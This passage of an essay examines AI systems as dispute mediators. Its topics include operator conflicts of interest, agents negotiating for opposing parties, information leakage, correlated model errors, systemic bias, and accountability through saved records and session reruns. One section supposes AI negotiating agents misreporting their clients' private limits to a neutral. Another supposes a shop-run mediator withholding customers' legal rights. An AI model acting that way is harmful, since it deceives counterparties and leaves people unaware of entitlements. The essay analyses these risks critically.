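Suppose, with invented figures, that a short legal summary saves an uninformed party $3,500 when it is right, that it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that each wrong summary does $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50 per dispute. The expected benefit is $3,325 multiplied by the share of disputes in which someone is uninformed. Giving the summary is worthwhile if that share is above about one in 66. The landlord loses the $3,500, but he has no claim to it. Unless a service can confirm that both sides know the law, it should inform them both. If the summary were wrong half the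 time and each error cost $2,000, the share would have to exceed 57 per cent, so a developer would have to measure accuracy before choosing this default.

### A customer and the company that runs the system

A shop that builds an AI "mediator" for its own customers' complaints is both the host and one of the parties. Anthropic wants Claude to treat messages from an operator, here the shop, like those of a fairly trusted manager, and messages from a user, here the customer, like those of a fairly trusted member of the public. That ranking makes sense for a help desk, but in a dispute between the shop and a customer it lets one party instruct the mediator, which no rule on impartiality would allow.

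The shop profits most if the mediator acts as a facilitator. Suppose 6,000 customers a year are legally entitled to an $80 refund but don't know it, and would accept a $20 voucher. If the system only helps them express their complaint politely and passes on the shop's offer, the shop pays $120,000. If the system tells them about the refund, the shop pays $480,000. The shop therefore saves $360,000 a year by using a mediator that doesn't tell customers their legal rights, without the system having to lie.

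A human mediator may also take her whole fee from one side, but she answers to a profession, and the paying side does not give her written instructions on what she may mention. In slides for designers of online dispute systems, Santa Clara University (2026) lists "following the money" and "perverse incentives" among the ethical problems and observes that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court".

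Promises by developers cover only part of this. OpenAI's commitment never to use standing instructions to compromise objectivity applies to products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT, not to a shop's instructions. Anthropic's ban on turning Claude against users does apply to the shop, which is an operator. Telling Claude to deny that customers had a right to a refund would clearly break the ban. An instruction to discuss only delivery and vouchers looks like an ordinary business restriction, and Claude would probably follow it while telling customers that it couldn't discuss their legal rights. A customer who understood the hint could look for advice elsewhere.

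To be honest with customers, the shop should call the system its complaints assistant. A customer can then be as sceptical of its advice as she would be of a sales clerk's, and bring her own adviser. If the shop wants to offer mediation, an independent organisation should write the system's instructions and run it as an informing neutral, for a fee that doesn't depend on results. The organisation would still want the shop's business the next year, so someone other than the shop should choose the organisation.

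Some platforms fall between these two cases. Prince describes how eBay's system, which started from the principles of mediation and later became more automated, came to resolve millions of disputes a year. eBay runs the system but is not a party to the disputes between buyers and sellers. It has a reason to be fair to both groups because it needs them to keep trading, but a seller with ten thousand sales matters more to its business than one buyer.

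### Agents on both sides

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as negotiating a price. Anthropic expects that Claude will sometimes negotiate for one person against an agent working for another, possibly a second copy of Claude. Each party then already has its own representative, and the remaining question is what kind of neutral third party, if any, they should have.

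A neutral can compare the parties' private limits. Prince mentions Smartsettle and Cybersettle, systems that look for areas of agreement and generate options. Suppose the tenant, who now knows about her defence, would pay up to $3,700 and the landlord would accept $2,700, as in the earlier example. If both agents report these limits truthfully and the neutral splits the difference, she pays $3,200.

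But each agent has a reason to misreport its client's limit. If only the tenant's agent does so, reporting $3,000, the price falls to $2,850. If only the landlord's agent does so, reporting $3,400, the price rises to $3,550. If both do, the tenant's reported limit is below the landlord's, and the neutral announces that no agreement is possible. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with the other side, which would help if both agents were, but neither can be sure that the other is. The neutral could reduce the problem by inviting a second round of reports before it announces failure, though agents that expected a second round would exaggerate more in the first.

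The same example shows why secrets are hard to keep. A developer can test whether a neutral leaks by running the negotiation twice, with the landlord's private limit first at $2,700 and then at $3,400, and comparing the messages the tenant's agent receives. If the neutral uses the limits to find a price, the messages must differ, so some of the secret always gets out. The neutral can only reduce how much, for example by announcing a range instead of a figure, and explain this to the parties before they confide in it. Human mediators also leak through their proposals, but nobody can rerun their sessions to measure it.

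Errors are harder to catch when both agents and the neutral use the same model. If that model is wrong about how local courts treat unheated apartments, all three will make the same mistake. Two lawyers who trained separately are more likely to disagree, which prompts somebody to check. Running the informing neutral on a different model, and giving it a legal summary that a lawyer has reviewed, restores some of that protection.

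The neutral must also make sure that the people themselves have agreed, not just their agents. Self-determination belongs to the tenant, and her agent may have accepted terms that she would refuse, perhaps because she never told it how much she wants to keep the apartment. The AFCC family standards require mediators to encourage voluntary decisions by the parties at every stage. A neutral between agents could meet that standard by sending each person the main terms in plain language and waiting for them to confirm. This is a reason to prefer the informing neutral to a facilitator that closes the deal once both agents accept.

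### People outside the conversation

Anthropic wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, and to refuse an operator's instructions that would cause others significant harm. In the case of the neighbour with the ruined ceiling, this is closer to Susskind's view than to Stulberg's. A system that followed this guidance would at least ask the landlord and the tenant what will happen to the apartment below.

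A joint adviser is the most dangerous role for the neighbour. The landlord and the tenant both gain from leaving the pipe alone, so a system that tries hard to advance both their interests has a strong reason to recommend the deal. Separate representatives have the same problem, since each serves a party who gains. Only a neutral has any reason to mention the neighbour. A facilitator can only ask whether the neighbour might complain. An informing neutral can include serious harm to outsiders in its stated minimum and decline to write the agreement unless the landlord repairs the pipe. The parties can still write it themselves, but the landlord will have to explain to the tenant why he does not want to make the repair.

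The people affected also include everyone who later brings a dispute to the same system. McCrory's reply to Susskind, that nobody can know what precedent an agreement will set, was a good answer for human mediators, who work separately and in private. But a single model may handle thousands of similar disputes in much the same way.

Suppose a model's bias shifts settlements towards landlords by 3 per cent of the amount in dispute. In a $2,000 dispute, the tenant loses $60 and will never notice. Over 100,000 such disputes, tenants lose $6 million. A human mediator with the same bias who handled a hundred such cases a year would cost tenants $6,000 a year, and some of her colleagues would probably favour tenants.

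Frequent users can also learn what the model tends to propose. If it usually suggests half of the unpaid rent, a landlord with forty apartments will soon notice and may add disputed charges to every claim. Mondaq's *Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute?* reports that the American Arbitration Association planned a simulator that would use the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to generate trial decisions in commercial and construction disputes. Such a tool could show a tenant, at low cost, how she might fare without a settlement, but it could also let a large company test fifty versions of its claim and submit the one with the highest predicted award.

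This weighs against every role in which the system proposes figures, and it is the best argument for the facilitator. An informing neutral can partly answer it by explaining the law and leaving the figures to the parties. The system's operator could also count its settlements and publish what landlords and tenants received, as LaFree and Rack did in Albuquerque. A company with 100,000 agreements can see what pattern they form, which McCrory's mediator could not know about hers.

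### Who answers for a mistake

A human mediator who misbehaves can lose her certificate or her reputation and, very occasionally, be successfully sued. These penalties would not work on a program, so only the organisation that runs it can be held accountable. The American Arbitration Association accepts this in its standards, which call on administrators to establish human ownership of AI.

SB 574 offers a possible model. It changes the complaints procedure in California's voluntary certification scheme for firms that provide mediators and arbitrators. The State Bar, or a professional body it approves, will receive and investigate complaints that a certified firm broke the ethical standards. If one party to a mediation had no lawyer, the firm must hand over relevant records despite the usual confidentiality of mediation, except for material covered by lawyer-client privilege, which it can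 hand over only if the privilege holders consent. The State Bar may then publish the names of firms that broke the rules. The scheme requires a firm's "mediators" to meet ethical standards, but the section does not define the word, so it is unclear whether software counts as a mediator.

Access to records would be especially useful with an AI mediator, because the system can keep every word. In the *Valchine* case, the court had to rely on what people remembered of a long day in separate rooms. With a full record, an investigator could check whether the AI had revealed a confidence, misstated the law or invented a deadline. The investigator could also rerun the session with the parties' positions reversed to see whether the AI treated them alike.

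McCrory's warning about lawsuits over an agreement's terms applies to companies too. Complaints should therefore be about what the system did during the session, including whether it gave both sides the information they were promised, not whether another settlement would have been better.

Rerunning a session works only if the company has kept the model and instructions it used that day. Developers replace their models often, and a company can rewrite its instructions in a minute. By the time the tenant learns of her defence and complains, the system that let her sign may no longer exist unless someone has required the company to keep a copy.
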